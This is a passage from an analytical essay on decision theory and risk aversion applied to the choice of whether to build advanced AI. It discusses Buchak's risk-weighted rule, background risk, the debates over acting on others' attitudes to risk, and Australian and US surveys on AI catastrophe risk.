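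Their other objection concerns groups. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will work. If both people are averse to making no difference, they choose the safe projects, which together save four lives but do some harm. If both chose the risky projects, they would save four lives without the harm. A field of AI safety researchers who all avoid projects that will probably fail could do worse in the same way, since a set of such projects can be much less risky than any one of them.

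### How the attitudes rank causes

In *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, the research organisation Rethink Priorities compares these attitudes quantitatively. Its model covers projects to reduce existential risk, campaigns for the welfare of hens and shrimp, and health programmes such as mosquito nets. For existential risk, it distinguishes cautious projects from risky ones, which have a larger expected benefit but are less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire.

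The scores below count powers of ten, so a score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit per $1,000 spent. A negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between attitudes, so only scores in the same column are comparable. The two existential risk rows assume that a project's effects last between 10,000 and 100,000 years.

| Project | Neutral about risk | Averse to making no difference | Averse to the worst outcomes | Averse to the worst outcomes and to ambiguity |
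|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky work on existential risk | 5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Cautious work on existential risk | 4 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Mosquito nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A donor who wants to avoid the worst outcomes still puts existential risk first. If that donor is also strongly averse to ambiguity, the risky projects count as harmful, since they might raise the danger they aim to reduce, but the cautious ones stay at the top. A donor who fears making no difference rejects both kinds and chooses to help hens, and also ranks mosquito nets above any work on existential risk.

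On one of the difference-making rules, even a mild version of this fear rules out every existential risk project in the model. This holds for a donor who would want at least a 3 percent chance of saving 1,000 people before giving up the certainty of saving 10. With a power function, that preference corresponds to a k of about 1.3, which makes this donor less cautious than Pettigrew's.

Rethink Priorities warns that many of the inputs are guesses, and the existential risk projects drop to roughly the level of the animal campaigns if their effects last only 100 to 1,000 years. The model also leaves out the risk of vast future suffering. Its worst states combine an existential catastrophe with the present suffering of hens and shrimp, so preventing the catastrophe always looks like insurance against them. Including futures worse than extinction could shift the column for people averse to the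 worst outcomes towards work against those futures and away from work on survival alone. This would not much reassure someone who fears making no difference, because most work against those futures is at least as speculative as work on survival.

The attitudes therefore point in different directions on AI, and several of them depend on beliefs that caution can't supply:

| Rule | What matters under it | Direction on advanced AI |
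|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to consumption | How much richer people become, and whether they survive | Against at γ of 2 or more, unless AI also lengthens lives |
| Diminishing returns to years of life | The years that existing people gain or lose | For, unless people would gamble their lives only at very good odds, or AI could lead to lives worse than death |
| Diminishing returns to total value | How large the good and miserable futures are | Against the option with the greater danger of misery, more strongly as the stakes grow |
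| Risk-weighted expected utility | The probability and rank of each outcome | Against in case A at high k, for in case B |
| Ambiguity aversion | The lowest and highest expected utility on credible odds | Against if the pessimistic forecast is worse with AI than without it |
| Maximin | The worst outcome that the person counts as possible | None if lasting misery is possible either way |
| Difference-making risk aversion | The change that a person's own choice makes | Against building, and also against speculative work on AI safety |

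## How the other risks humanity faces affect the verdict

So far, this report has used each attitude to risk to judge the choice about AI in isolation. But humanity will face wars, pandemics and many uncertain choices whatever it decides about AI, and a risk-averse person may refuse a gamble on its own but accept it alongside others.

### Two bets are safer than one

Suppose a bet gives an even chance of winning 300 or losing 100. With r(x) = x², the bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 400 = 0, so a person with this attitude doesn't care whether they take it. Two independent bets of this kind give a one in four chance of losing 200, an even chance of winning 200 and a one in four chance of winning 600. Together they are worth −200 + 0.75² × 400 + 0.25² × 400 = 50. A win on one bet more than makes up for a loss on the other, so the chance of ending up behind falls from a half to a quarter.

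This works only if the coins are separate. If one coin decides both bets, the pair is a single bet at double the stakes and is worth 0 again. If one bet wins exactly when the other loses, the pair always yields 200.

Splitting a gamble into many small ones therefore makes it worth much more. At k = 2, a hundred separate even bets of losing 1 or winning 2 are worth about 41.5, while one even bet of losing 100 or winning 200 is worth −25, although the expected gain is 50 in both cases.

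### Stefánsson's two arguments

Stefánsson's *Longtermism and social risk-taking* argues that people who plan for the long term should take more risks with public policy than people who have the same attitude to risk but judge each policy on its own. His example is an even chance of losing 1 unit of wellbeing or gaining 2.

In his first argument, a planner expects to face many such gambles. At k = 2, one is worth −0.25 and two are worth −0.125, but three are worth about 0.09, so a planner who considers three together accepts them all. But the gambles come one at a time. A planner who knows they will refuse the last gamble must judge the one before it on its own, so they refuse that one too, and so on back to the first. To benefit from accepting all three, the planner must make a plan and keep to it even when they would prefer not to. Some philosophers, including Stefánsson, think this is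 irrational, but he points out that governments often bind themselves by law, for example by forbidding politicians to interfere with the central bank's interest rate.

His second argument doesn't need such a plan, because it relies on risks that society will face anyway. The planner thinks total future wellbeing has a 50 percent chance of being 100, a 20 percent chance of being 0, a 20 percent chance of being 200, a 5 percent chance of being −5, and a 5 percent chance of being 205. At k = 2, this future is worth 62.03. Adding the gamble raises its value to 62.27, so the planner accepts it. If total wellbeing were certain to be 100, adding the gamble would lower the future's value from 100 to 99.75.

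When the gamble is considered alone, its loss is always the worst outcome, so the loss gets a weight of 0.75. When the future is already uncertain, the loss and the gain can each occur in good worlds or bad ones, so their weights become nearly equal. The gain then outweighs the loss because it is twice as large.

Stefánsson limits both arguments to gambles that can't cause a catastrophe, and he expects the future to be risky but favourable. For the first argument, the gambles must also be roughly independent. Reopening preschools and high schools during the Covid-19 pandemic were not independent gambles, because if one went badly the other probably would too. The possible harm must also be small compared with everything else at stake. A harm that is small each year isn't small if it lasts for generations, so it matters whether anyone can stop a policy that fails. Sweden opened its state-funded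 school system to private companies in the 1990s. Stefánsson says that most experts now consider the experiment harmful, but the companies that profit from it have lobbied successfully to keep it.

### Does caution disappear in the long run?

If bundling always worked, the risk-averse verdicts on AI might not hold. Thoma's *Risk aversion and the long run* (2019) argues that people who apply Buchak's rule to whole courses of action end up choosing much as expected utility maximisers do. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* makes a similar argument about moral choices for all but the most risk-averse people.

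Wilkinson proves part of this in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* For any continuous risk function, if one option has a higher expected value than another, it is also better when both are repeated enough times. The other gambles in a person's life can play the same role as repetitions. But he also shows that the number of repetitions needed can be very large. In his example, one charity cures one person of blindness for certain, and another has a 1 percent chance of curing 101. He says that 11 repetitions make the second charity better at k = 2, but this can't be right, because 11 repetitions have only about a 10 percent chance of curing anyone. Buchak's formula values them at about 1.1 cures, against 11 from the safe charity. The risky charity becomes better only after about 320,000 repetitions, so Wilkinson's case for the survival of risk aversion is stronger than he claims.

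High stakes matter even more for AI. A large enough gamble will still look too risky, however many ordinary gambles someone faces. Suppose a person with k = 2 expects to take 10,000 independent bets, each with an even chance of losing 1 or winning 2. They will gain about 5,000 in total, give or take a few hundred. They would accept one more even bet of losing 150 or winning 300, but refuse one of losing 200 or winning 400, even though they would almost certainly still be thousands ahead after losing it.

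Wilkinson's examples of rare, high-stakes choices include President Truman's decision whether to use nuclear weapons on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The decision whether to build superintelligence would be at least as hard to treat as one bet among thousands.

### When background uncertainty settles the matter

Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) supports a stronger version of Stefánsson's second argument. It shows that if a person is uncertain enough about the value their choice can't affect, the option with the higher expected value can have a better chance of reaching any given level of total value. When it does, Buchak's rule prefers that option at any k.

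Suppose an action has an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. If it succeeds, it raises total value past a given level when the rest of the world was up to 2 units short of that level. If it fails, it drops total value below the level when the rest of the world was up to 1 unit above it. The first range is twice as wide as the second, so if the probability over the rest of the world's value is spread thinly enough, the first range is also more likely, whatever the level.

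In Tarsney's illustration, a person is 95 percent sure that the value of the rest of the world lies within 500 lives of a central estimate. An action has a 50 percent chance of causing one death and a probability p of saving two lives. Its expected value is positive if p exceeds 25 percent. If p exceeds about 25.2 percent, acting also gives a better chance than not acting of reaching any given level of total value. If the action could save 2,000 lives instead of two, these thresholds are 0.025 percent and about 0.3 percent. Background uncertainty therefore gives much less support to taking long shots.

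The background must also have thick tails, meaning that probability can't fall too quickly as values get more extreme. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) proves that this condition is necessary. Larger gambles need a larger background. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues calculate in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2020) that anyone who prefers more money to less should accept an even bet of losing $10 or winning $11 if their other financial risks have thick tails and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of $200. For a bet a hundred times as large, the required standard deviation is about $20,000.

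In the invented cases A and B, the best future was worth 100. Very cautious people refused to build in case A, although building had the higher expected utility. A thick-tailed background with a standard deviation of about 70 would make building better there at every k. In case B, not building was only narrowly ahead on average, and the background would need a standard deviation of about 2,600 to make not building better at every k.

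The same calculation undermines Pettigrew's case for hastening extinction. With his numbers, reducing extinction risk is better at every level of caution if the background has a standard deviation of about 30% of the value of the long happy future.

It is doubtful that anyone should count such a background. It has to consist of value that AI can't change, such as the happiness and suffering of creatures that have already lived, or of civilisations in distant galaxies. Nuclear war and pandemics don't qualify, because they threaten the same future as AI. Tarsney argues that people who care about the total value in the universe should be extremely uncertain about it, since nobody knows an upper limit to the universe's size. He admits that the universe may be infinite, and that he has little to say about how his argument would work in that case.

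Someone who cares about risks to humanity's own future can reject this background as irrelevant. Mu and colleagues note that people often judge gambles separately from their other risks. Among clients of a US bank whose median wealth was over $10 million, 71 percent turned down a hypothetical bet with equal chances of losing $500 and winning $550. Judging a gamble separately looks like a mistake when the other risks are to the same bank balance, but it is less clearly a mistake to ignore the welfare of unknown aliens when deciding whether to risk everyone on Earth.

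### Why AI is hard to pool

In another of Stefánsson's examples, a doctor considers a treatment that gives each patient an even chance of losing 1 unit of wellbeing or gaining 2. With a hundred patients whose results are independent, the chance that the group loses wellbeing overall is only about 4 in 10,000. An AI that might take control of the world is more like a treatment whose result is the same for every patient. All eight billion people would gain or lose together, so their number gives no protection. At k = 2, the gamble is worth −0.25 per person whether it affects one person or all of them.

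AI could also end the series. Money lost on one bet can be won back on the next, but an extinct species takes no more bets. Suppose humanity's future is worth 100, and each of several new technologies would add 10 but has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone:

| Technologies adopted | Expected utility | Value at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 104.5 | 99.3 |
| 10 | 119.7 | 71.7 |

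A risk-averse person only just refuses one of these technologies but firmly refuses ten together, because the chances of extinction accumulate.

A long view can therefore make people more cautious about AI. Stefánsson imagines a planner offered a gamble with equal chances of gaining 2 units and of extinction, which here means losing the chance to take later gambles. If only two of the usual gambles lie ahead, a planner with k = 2 loses nothing by extinction, because the pair isn't worth taking. If a hundred lie ahead, refusing the gamble that risks extinction is worth about 41.5 and accepting it about 11. This reasoning relies on expecting a good future without AI.

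Correlation between AI and other dangers can count for or against building AI. Rivalry between great powers, for example, might make careless AI development, war and repression all more likely. If AI fails in the same worlds that suffer the other setbacks, the losses pile up in those worlds, which counts against building. For extinction, the effect is the opposite, because humanity can go extinct only once. Suppose another disaster has a 20 percent chance of ending humanity, and AI has a 10 percent chance. Humanity's chance of survival is 72 percent if the two dangers are independent. It is 80 percent if AI kills everyone only in worlds where the other disaster would have done so anyway, and 70 percent if AI does so only in worlds where the other disaster would not have.

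### AI as a hedge

The calculation changes if AI prevents other disasters. Stefánsson notes that risk-averse people usually welcome gambles whose results offset each other, and some AI optimists expect superintelligence to stop pandemics and wars that people can't. In the last example, suppose that AI removes the other danger completely if it doesn't kill everyone. Humanity then has a 90 percent chance of surviving with AI and an 80 percent chance without it. If the future is equally good either way, everyone who wants humanity to survive should build it, however risk-averse they are. If AI removed less than about 44 percent of the other danger, humanity would be less likely to survive with AI than without it.

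Building advanced AI may lower the risk of extinction but make a miserable future more likely. Suppose the chances of a good future, extinction and a miserable future are 80, 18 and 2 percent without AI, and 90, 5 and 5 percent with it. If these outcomes have utilities of 100, 0 and −100, then at k = 2 building is worth about 71 and not building about 60. Only people with k above about 11 would choose not to build.

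Nobody has shown that AI would be such a good hedge, and it could add to the dangers it is supposed to reduce, for instance by helping terrorists design a pandemic pathogen. If AI arrived after the most dangerous decades of another threat, it would remove little of that threat but still bring its own risk.

### One large gamble or many small ones

Judging gambles as a bundle supports many small gambles much more than one large one. Limited AI systems could count as small gambles if people tried them in separate places, could withdraw them, and lost little when they failed. A hospital's trial of a diagnostic tool is an example. A risk-averse government that refuses each trial separately is probably being too cautious, because the successes across all the trials would likely outweigh the failures.

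Small steps in AI development don't always meet these conditions. If several companies use the same method to control their systems, a flaw in the method could affect all of them. Businesses that depend on a harmful system may lobby to keep it, as the Swedish school companies did. And a hundred steps that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction add up to a risk of almost 10 percent. Dividing a dangerous project into stages helps a cautious person only if people can stop between stages and learn enough from each one to decide whether to continue.

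## Whether to be risk-averse on others' behalf

Many decision theorists think Buchak's rule is irrational. If they are right, nobody should use it to decide about AI or anything else. Even if Sheila may use it to plan a birding trip, a company or government that builds advanced AI takes risks with other people's lives, and those people may be more or less cautious than whoever makes the decision.

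### Is the rule rational?

In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Rachael Briggs describes Buchak's theory as an account of ideal rationality, not of how people actually choose. So Buchak can't defend it just by pointing out that most people prefer lottery A to B and D to C in Allais's example. Those preferences violate the sure-thing principle, the principle that an event should not affect the choice between two options if both have the same result in that event. In Allais's example, that event is drawing any ticket from 12 to 100.

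Buchak replies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that an option's value as a means to someone's ends depends on features of the whole option. Tickets 1 to 11 therefore have no fixed value apart from the lottery they belong to, and anyone who insists that they do is assuming expected utility theory rather than arguing for it. This answers the objection, but a person who finds the sure-thing principle obvious has no reason to give it up.

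Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, takes a different approach. He argues that expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory allows. His method treats an outcome as a different thing in each gamble, and multiplies its utility by its decision weight divided by its probability. Buchak applies the method to a gamble with three outcomes, using r(x) = x²:

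| | Worst | Middle | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Weight | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Adjusted utility | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Adjusted utility after subtracting 5 from every utility | −3.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The average of the adjusted utilities is 4.14, which equals the gamble's risk-weighted value, but the best outcome now has the lowest utility. Subtracting 5 from all the original utilities changes no choice, but it moves the best outcome from the bottom of the adjusted ranking to the top. Buchak concludes that the adjusted numbers match no recognisable feature of anyone's preferences. This dispute matters less for a decision about AI than it seems to, because if Pettigrew's method works, a cautious refusal to build AI can still be rational under a theory with a different name.

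Pettigrew also argues that people who don't maximise expected utility make needlessly inaccurate estimates of their options' values. Suppose one bet on a fair coin pays 100 on heads and another pays 100 on tails. A risk-neutral person values each at 50, and a risk-averse person with k = 2 values each at 25. However the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other 0, so the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the risk-neutral person and 6,250 for the risk-averse one. Buchak answers that decision theory should rank options, not forecast how they will turn out, and that a risk-averse person cares more about errors at the bad end than at the good end. She concedes that her theory can't describe people as trying to estimate the values of their options accurately, if accuracy ignores how good or bad the true value is.

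### Plans and free tests

Briggs's main objection concerns choices made in stages. The Allais tickets can stand for a government's decision about whether to launch a new AI system. Suppose there is an 89 percent chance that the system is too weak to matter, in which case the future is worth 1 whether or not the government launches it. There is a 10 percent chance that the system is powerful and safe, so that launching it would make the future worth 2, and a 1 percent chance that it is powerful and would kill everyone if launched, an outcome worth 0. Holding back is worth 1 for certain, while launching is worth about 0.99 at k = 2, so the government holds back.

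Suppose a free test could show whether the system is powerful. If it is, launching has a 10 in 11 chance of a future worth 2. That prospect is worth about 1.65, so the government would launch. Running the test therefore leads to the same prospect that the government ranked below holding back. A government that foresees this will refuse the test, even if offered a small payment to accept. Yet it could have taken the payment, run the test and held back anyway, which would certainly have been better than refusing.

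Buchak distinguishes three ways of handling such cases:

- A naive chooser takes whatever looks best at each moment, without regard to earlier or later choices. This government runs the test and launches.
- A sophisticated chooser predicts their own later choices and works around them. This government refuses the test.
- A resolute chooser makes a plan and keeps to it. This government runs the test, takes the payment and holds back.

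Buchak agrees with Briggs that a naive chooser who follows her rule is irrational, but they disagree about the sophisticated chooser. Briggs argues that the better sequence was available, since the government could have taken each step in it. Buchak replies that sophisticated choice makes sense only if a person has no more control over their later selves than over other people. In that case, nobody at any single time can choose to test and then hold back. The situation is like a game in which two players each do the best they can, given what the other does, and end up with an outcome both like less than another they could have reached together. That is unfortunate, but neither player is irrational. If a person is instead a single agent over time, they should be resolute, and then they lose nothing. Buchak concedes that people who accept her theory can't hold both that they should choose sophisticatedly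 and that norms of rationality apply to the person over time.

Governments fit the picture of separate selves fairly well, because elections replace the people in charge. A law against launching would help a government be resolute, but a later parliament could repeal it.

Buchak's defence that free information can mislead has some force here, because a government that launches after the test still has a 1 in 11 chance of killing everyone. But many people will think a rule is flawed if it can require a government to ignore a free safety test, and this is probably the most serious objection in the case of AI. A cautious government can avoid the problem only by committing in advance.

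Briggs also objects that the rule makes decisions hard to simplify. Her example is a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may have a topping. An expected utility maximiser can average the cursed and uncursed cases separately, then combine the results. Buchak shows that her rule also allows people to value two groups of outcomes separately if every outcome in one is worse than every outcome in the other, as with cursed and uncursed yogurts. It doesn't allow this for yogurts with and without a topping, since each group includes both good and bad results. Similarly, a cautious person can assess the futures in which AI goes badly separately from those in which it goes well. They can't separately assess the futures in which one country develops AI first and those in which its rival does, if either could turn out well or badly.

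*No escape from Allais* (2019) lists technical and philosophical problems with two further replies by Buchak. None of the objections above shows that a cautious person who makes plans and keeps to them will choose an option that is certain to be worse than another available one, so it seems reasonable to treat the rule as a permissible way to decide which risks to take for oneself.

### Choosing for someone else

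Buchak gives an example in which an acquaintance has hurt a muscle, and you don't know whether it is a spasm or a pull. Heat would cure a spasm completely but cause intense pain if the muscle is pulled. Ice would leave mild pain if it is a pull and moderate pain if it is a spasm. If you don't know how this person feels about risk, Buchak thinks you should use ice, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

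Buchak generalises this into the Risk Principle. When you choose for another person, you should use their attitude to risk if you know it. If you don't, you should use the most risk-avoidant attitude that is reasonable. "Reasonable" is narrower than "rational" here, since an extremely timid attitude could be consistent without being one that others have to accommodate. Nobody knows the attitudes of people who don't exist yet, so Buchak concludes that decisions that mainly affect future people should be very cautious. She applies this to climate policy.

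How cautious the Risk Principle is depends on where reasonable caution ends. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2022) quotes Buchak's suggestion that caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit. Then r(½) is 1/6, and k is about 2.6 if r is a power function. At that level, Sheila would accept 17 species for certain in place of an even chance of 100. In case A, where building AI has a 70 percent chance of a wonderful future, not building is the better choice only when k exceeds 3.35, so a planner who followed the Risk Principle would still build. If the chance of the wonderful future were 50 percent and the chance of misery unchanged, the critical value would be 1.7, and the planner would refuse. The principle can therefore settle cases in which reasonable people would disagree, but it doesn't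 rule out every gamble with the future.

Pettigrew supports a similar idea with an example about eight hikers roped together on a snowy mountain. The leader has to decide at once whether to climb a dangerous stretch, where a fall would pull everyone down and injure them badly, or to turn back. All eight value the summit equally, fear injury equally and agree about the odds. Five would go on, but three are cautious enough to prefer turning back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, so the leader must give the cautious members' preferences more weight than their number alone would justify.

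Pettigrew finds Buchak's principle too strong. It would forbid you to take a risk for an acquaintance even if there were only a one in a million chance that they would reject it. Buchak defends the principle by arguing that although most people's liking chocolate ice cream is a reason to buy it for a stranger, a sizable minority's rejecting a risk is reason enough not to impose it, even if most people would accept it. Pettigrew agrees about sizable minorities but not about tiny ones. He adds that a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable citizens are cautious enough to oppose them.

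In his revised principle, the chooser combines the attitudes to risk that the affected people have, or probably have, and gives extra weight to the more cautious ones. The principle applies only when the choice might harm someone. Suppose you are booking a holiday for yourself and a cautious friend. Budapest is sure to be very good, while Bucharest could be merely good or wonderful. You may choose Bucharest despite your friend's caution, because neither outcome would harm anyone.

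Pettigrew leaves the amount of extra weight open, but suggests that one could take a weighted average of everyone's risk functions. Under Buchak's formula, the value of each option is then the same weighted average of its values to the individuals. In the version of case A with a 50 percent chance of the wonderful future, building is worth 20 points more than not building for risk-neutral people, and about 13.5 points less for people at k = 2.6. If each group is half the population, the planner builds when everyone counts equally, but narrowly refuses when each cautious person counts one and a half times as much as a risk-neutral one.

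This method of averaging, applied to Pettigrew's own numbers, works against his claim that everyone, cautious or not, should favour hastening extinction. A donation to the Happy Future Fund is worth about a billion units to a risk-neutral person and about minus 9 million to someone with k = 1.5. If risk-neutral people receive even 1 percent of the total weight and everyone else has k = 1.5, the group should prevent extinction. Pettigrew cites evidence that most people are risk-averse, but his conclusion would require nearly everyone to be, or a different way of combining people's attitudes to risk.

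### Consent as another explanation

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that the leader has to defer to the other hikers' attitudes to risk. They argue that a more natural explanation is that the leader shouldn't expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This also fits cases that Pettigrew has difficulty explaining. A doctor may carry out a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, without finding out how the patient feels about risk in general. You may give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, since a raffle ticket harms nobody. Pettigrew can explain the raffle only by adding a special restriction to cases of harm, which the appeal to consent doesn't need. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh claim only that such a duty explains common intuitions better, not that people really have it.

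Another objection is to giving cautious people extra weight. Buchak admits that this treats the complaint "you took too many risks for me" as more serious than "you took too few", and that no deeper principle supports the difference. A more even-handed planner could average the reasonable attitudes to risk, or rank one option above another only when all reasonable attitudes agree.

Another of their arguments concerns two people, Ann and Bob, who both have the common preferences in Allais's example. A government can choose between two policies:

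| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy: Ann | small benefit | small benefit | small benefit |
| First policy: Bob | large benefit | nothing | nothing |
| Second policy: Ann | large benefit | nothing | small benefit |
| Second policy: Bob | small benefit | small benefit | nothing |

Ann prefers the first policy because it makes her benefit certain. Bob prefers it because he will probably get nothing either way, and a 1 percent chance of a large benefit seems better to him than a 2 percent chance of a small one. But in every column the two policies give out the same benefits and differ only in who gets which. A planner who doesn't care whether a benefit goes to Ann or Bob should find the two policies equally good.

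These claims can't all be true:

- People's preferences about risk reflect what is in their best interest.
- Those preferences can be cautious in the way that Buchak's rule allows.
- A policy that is in everyone's best interest is better.
- An impartial planner is indifferent between policies with the same chances of the same patterns of benefits.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh recommend giving up the claim about best interests. On their view, an attitude to risk is a person's own way of pursuing their goals, and others have little reason to adopt it unless acting as that person's legal proxy or elected representative. They accept that someone could instead reject this form of impartiality.

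### Going against everyone's wishes

Pettigrew discusses a related problem. Suppose one person is risk-neutral and another is slightly cautious, with k = 1.4. Under the first option, the risk-neutral person gets 12 if a coin lands heads and −8 if it lands tails, and the cautious person gets 0 for certain. Under the second, the cautious person faces the same gamble and the risk-neutral person gets 1 for certain. Both prefer the first option, since the gamble is worth 2 to the risk-neutral person and −0.42 to the cautious one. But the total is 12 or −8 under the first option and 13 or −7 under the second, so the second has the higher total whichever way the coin lands. A planner who cares about total welfare will choose it, against both people's preferences.

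Pettigrew replies that this problem isn't specific to risk-weighted theories. The second option has the higher total however the coin lands, so any plausible decision rule applied to total welfare would choose it, including the expected utility rule that longtermists favour. The conflict arises because people may differ in their attitudes to risk, and he doesn't think the conflict alone makes those attitudes irrational.

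Mogensen accepts this as a defence of utilitarian planning but not of Pettigrew's principle. In his example, Afryea and Beom-seok each have a welfare of 5. A coin flip would give one of them 11 and the other 0. The total would certainly rise from 10 to 11, so a planner who looks at the total will flip the coin. But at k = 2 the flip is worth only 2.75 to each of them, and both would rather keep their 5, so a planner who wanted to respect their attitudes wouldn't flip it. Pettigrew's method combines their attitudes into one risk function and then applies it to a total that isn't at risk, so their caution has no effect. Mogensen objects that nobody can justify the flip as respect for the attitudes of the people affected, which was the reason for consulting those attitudes. He doesn't say that flipping the coin is wrong.

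An AI boom could have this structure, with total welfare nearly certain to rise but each person unsure whether they would become rich or lose their livelihood. Respect for individual attitudes to risk then counts against the boom.

### People who may never exist

In the cases so far, the same people exist whatever the planner chooses. But a decision about advanced AI changes who will be born, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that this makes consulting everyone's attitude to risk unworkable.

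In one of their cases, you can have a child in your turbulent twenties or a different child in your settled thirties. The earlier child has an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up to be cautious. The later child is certain to have a satisfied life, and would grow up to love risk. The earlier child's attitude would favour the safe option you didn't take, and the later child's would favour the gamble you didn't take. So if you should defer to the attitude of the person affected, you should have made the other choice whichever child you have.

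An obvious repair is to judge each option by the risk attitudes of the people it would create, but this can favor giving them worse prospects. In another case, any child you have will have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life. Living in a quiet suburb would make either life slightly better, but children there grow up cautious, while children in the city grow up to love risk. The suburban child would think poorly of the gamble of being born, and the city child would think well of it. The repaired rule therefore favors the city, even though the child's life would be slightly worse there whether it turned out happy or unhappy.

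This problem may matter in practice for AI, because the makers of digital minds could choose those minds' preferences. A company that judged its plans by the risk attitudes of the minds it was about to create could justify almost any gamble by designing them to favor risk.

Mogensen's argument is more general. To respect people's attitudes to risk, a planner must work out what each option is worth to each person and then combine the results. But someone who might never exist has no level of welfare in the outcomes where they don't exist, so the option has no risk-weighted value for them. Counting their welfare there as zero would solve the problem, but Mogensen finds this incredible, because people who don't exist have no level of welfare, just as they have no height.

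A planner might instead sort the outcomes by which people exist in them, work out each person's risk-weighted welfare within each group of outcomes, and then apply Buchak's rule to the totals. Mogensen credits Tim L. Williamson with an example that defeats this. The planner chooses between options G and H. Three states are equally likely, k is 2, and the table gives each person's welfare, with a dash where the person never exists:

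| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea, under G or H | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok, under G or H | – | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba, under G | 0 | 0 | – |
| Csaba, under H | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under G, each state contains a different set of people, so the totals are 4, 10 and 10, and the option is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 6 = 6.67. Under H, states 2 and 3 contain the same three people, so the planner first works out what an even chance between those two states is worth to each of them, which is 2.5 for Afryea, 2.5 for Beom-seok and 0.25 for Csaba. These add up to 5.25, so the option is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 1.25, or about 4.56. H scores much lower than G, although it differs only by adding Csaba, with a life worth living, to state 3.

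Mogensen knows of no rule that respects people's attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and also gives acceptable results when it varies. Someone could find one, but until then the planner can consider only the attitudes of people who will exist whatever happens.

### Who gambles for whom

About eight billion people already exist, whatever AI companies do. They have attitudes to risk that others can ask about, and an AI catastrophe would kill or enslave them without their consent. So Pettigrew's case for giving extra weight to the cautious and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's appeal to consent both support caution on their behalf.

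An elected government represents its citizens, so it has a reason to follow their attitudes to risk even on Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's view, though it doesn't represent the citizens of other countries, whom a failure would also harm. An AI company represents nobody except perhaps its owners. It would need the consent of the people it endangers, and its customers can't give that consent for everyone else. But people alive now also face disease, war and old age, and a government that blocks a technology that could have saved them is risking their lives too. The duty not to impose harm gives more weight to the deaths AI might cause than to those it might prevent. Ethicists have long disputed whether that is right, and decision theory doesn't settle it.

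The argument from others' attitudes is much weaker for people who don't exist yet, because their existence, and perhaps their attitudes, depend on the choice. A miserable future is just as bad, and a planner can still count every miserable life at its full probability and apply their own cautious risk function to the result. But the planner can't claim that future people's caution obliges everyone, including people who aren't cautious, to give such futures extra weight.

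Respect for others' attitudes therefore supports caution mainly about what could happen to people now alive. Extinction is among the worst outcomes for them, so this caution counts against a dangerous AI project more directly than against efforts to prevent extinction.

### What the public would accept

Surveys can show how much risk some of those people would accept. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports on a 2025 survey of 933 Australians that he helped run. As he describes the questions, half would refuse even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years if that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.

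Refusing a 1 percent risk is very cautious. Suppose a respondent has 40 years left, counts only their own years of life, and takes a catastrophe to mean immediate death. Accepting the offer gives them a 99 percent chance of 60 years. With r(x) = x^k, they should refuse only if k is above about 40. At Buchak's limit of reasonable caution, they should accept a risk of up to about 14 percent. Diminishing returns to years of life could explain the refusal, but only if γ were about 0.98, far above Bostrom's 0.26.

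The respondents may have been thinking about more than their own lives. A risk-neutral person who counts future generations equally would refuse the same offer if a catastrophe meant extinction and they expected humanity to otherwise last about 2,000 more years at its present size, with lives worth living. Others may have distrusted the companies making the offer, since only 23 percent of the sample trusted technology companies to ensure AI safety. The survey is therefore good evidence that many people would refuse the gamble, but we can infer little from it about their attitudes to risk.

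Support for the 10-year delay is easier to explain. The delay removes 4.5 percentage points of risk, and Noetel's description of the question includes no drawback except the wait. People who hoped that AI would give them Bostrom's 1,400 extra years might answer differently, because about 60 million people die each year, and roughly 7 percent of those now alive would die during the delay. The delay is also assumed to work, so respondents who thought a reckless rival might use the time to build AI first could have supported it and still opposed a real one.

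Noetel's "4,000 times" comes from a comparison with aviation. In the survey, 94 percent of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying, which kills about 150 people a year. Noetel likens the risk that expert forecasters see in AI, a 2 to 12 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100, to five Dreamliners crashing every day. With 300 people on each, that would be about 550,000 deaths a year. Because the comparison uses average deaths, it doesn't depend on respondents' attitudes to risk. The gap would be wider for a public that was especially averse to losing everyone at once.

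Other polls cover policy or the overall balance of good and harm. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. In Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64 percent of Australian respondents said the potential risks of AI to society outweigh the potential benefits, up from 52 percent in 2024, and 34 percent said the reverse. These answers show growing worry, but someone could give any of them and still accept a 5 percent chance of catastrophe for a large enough benefit.

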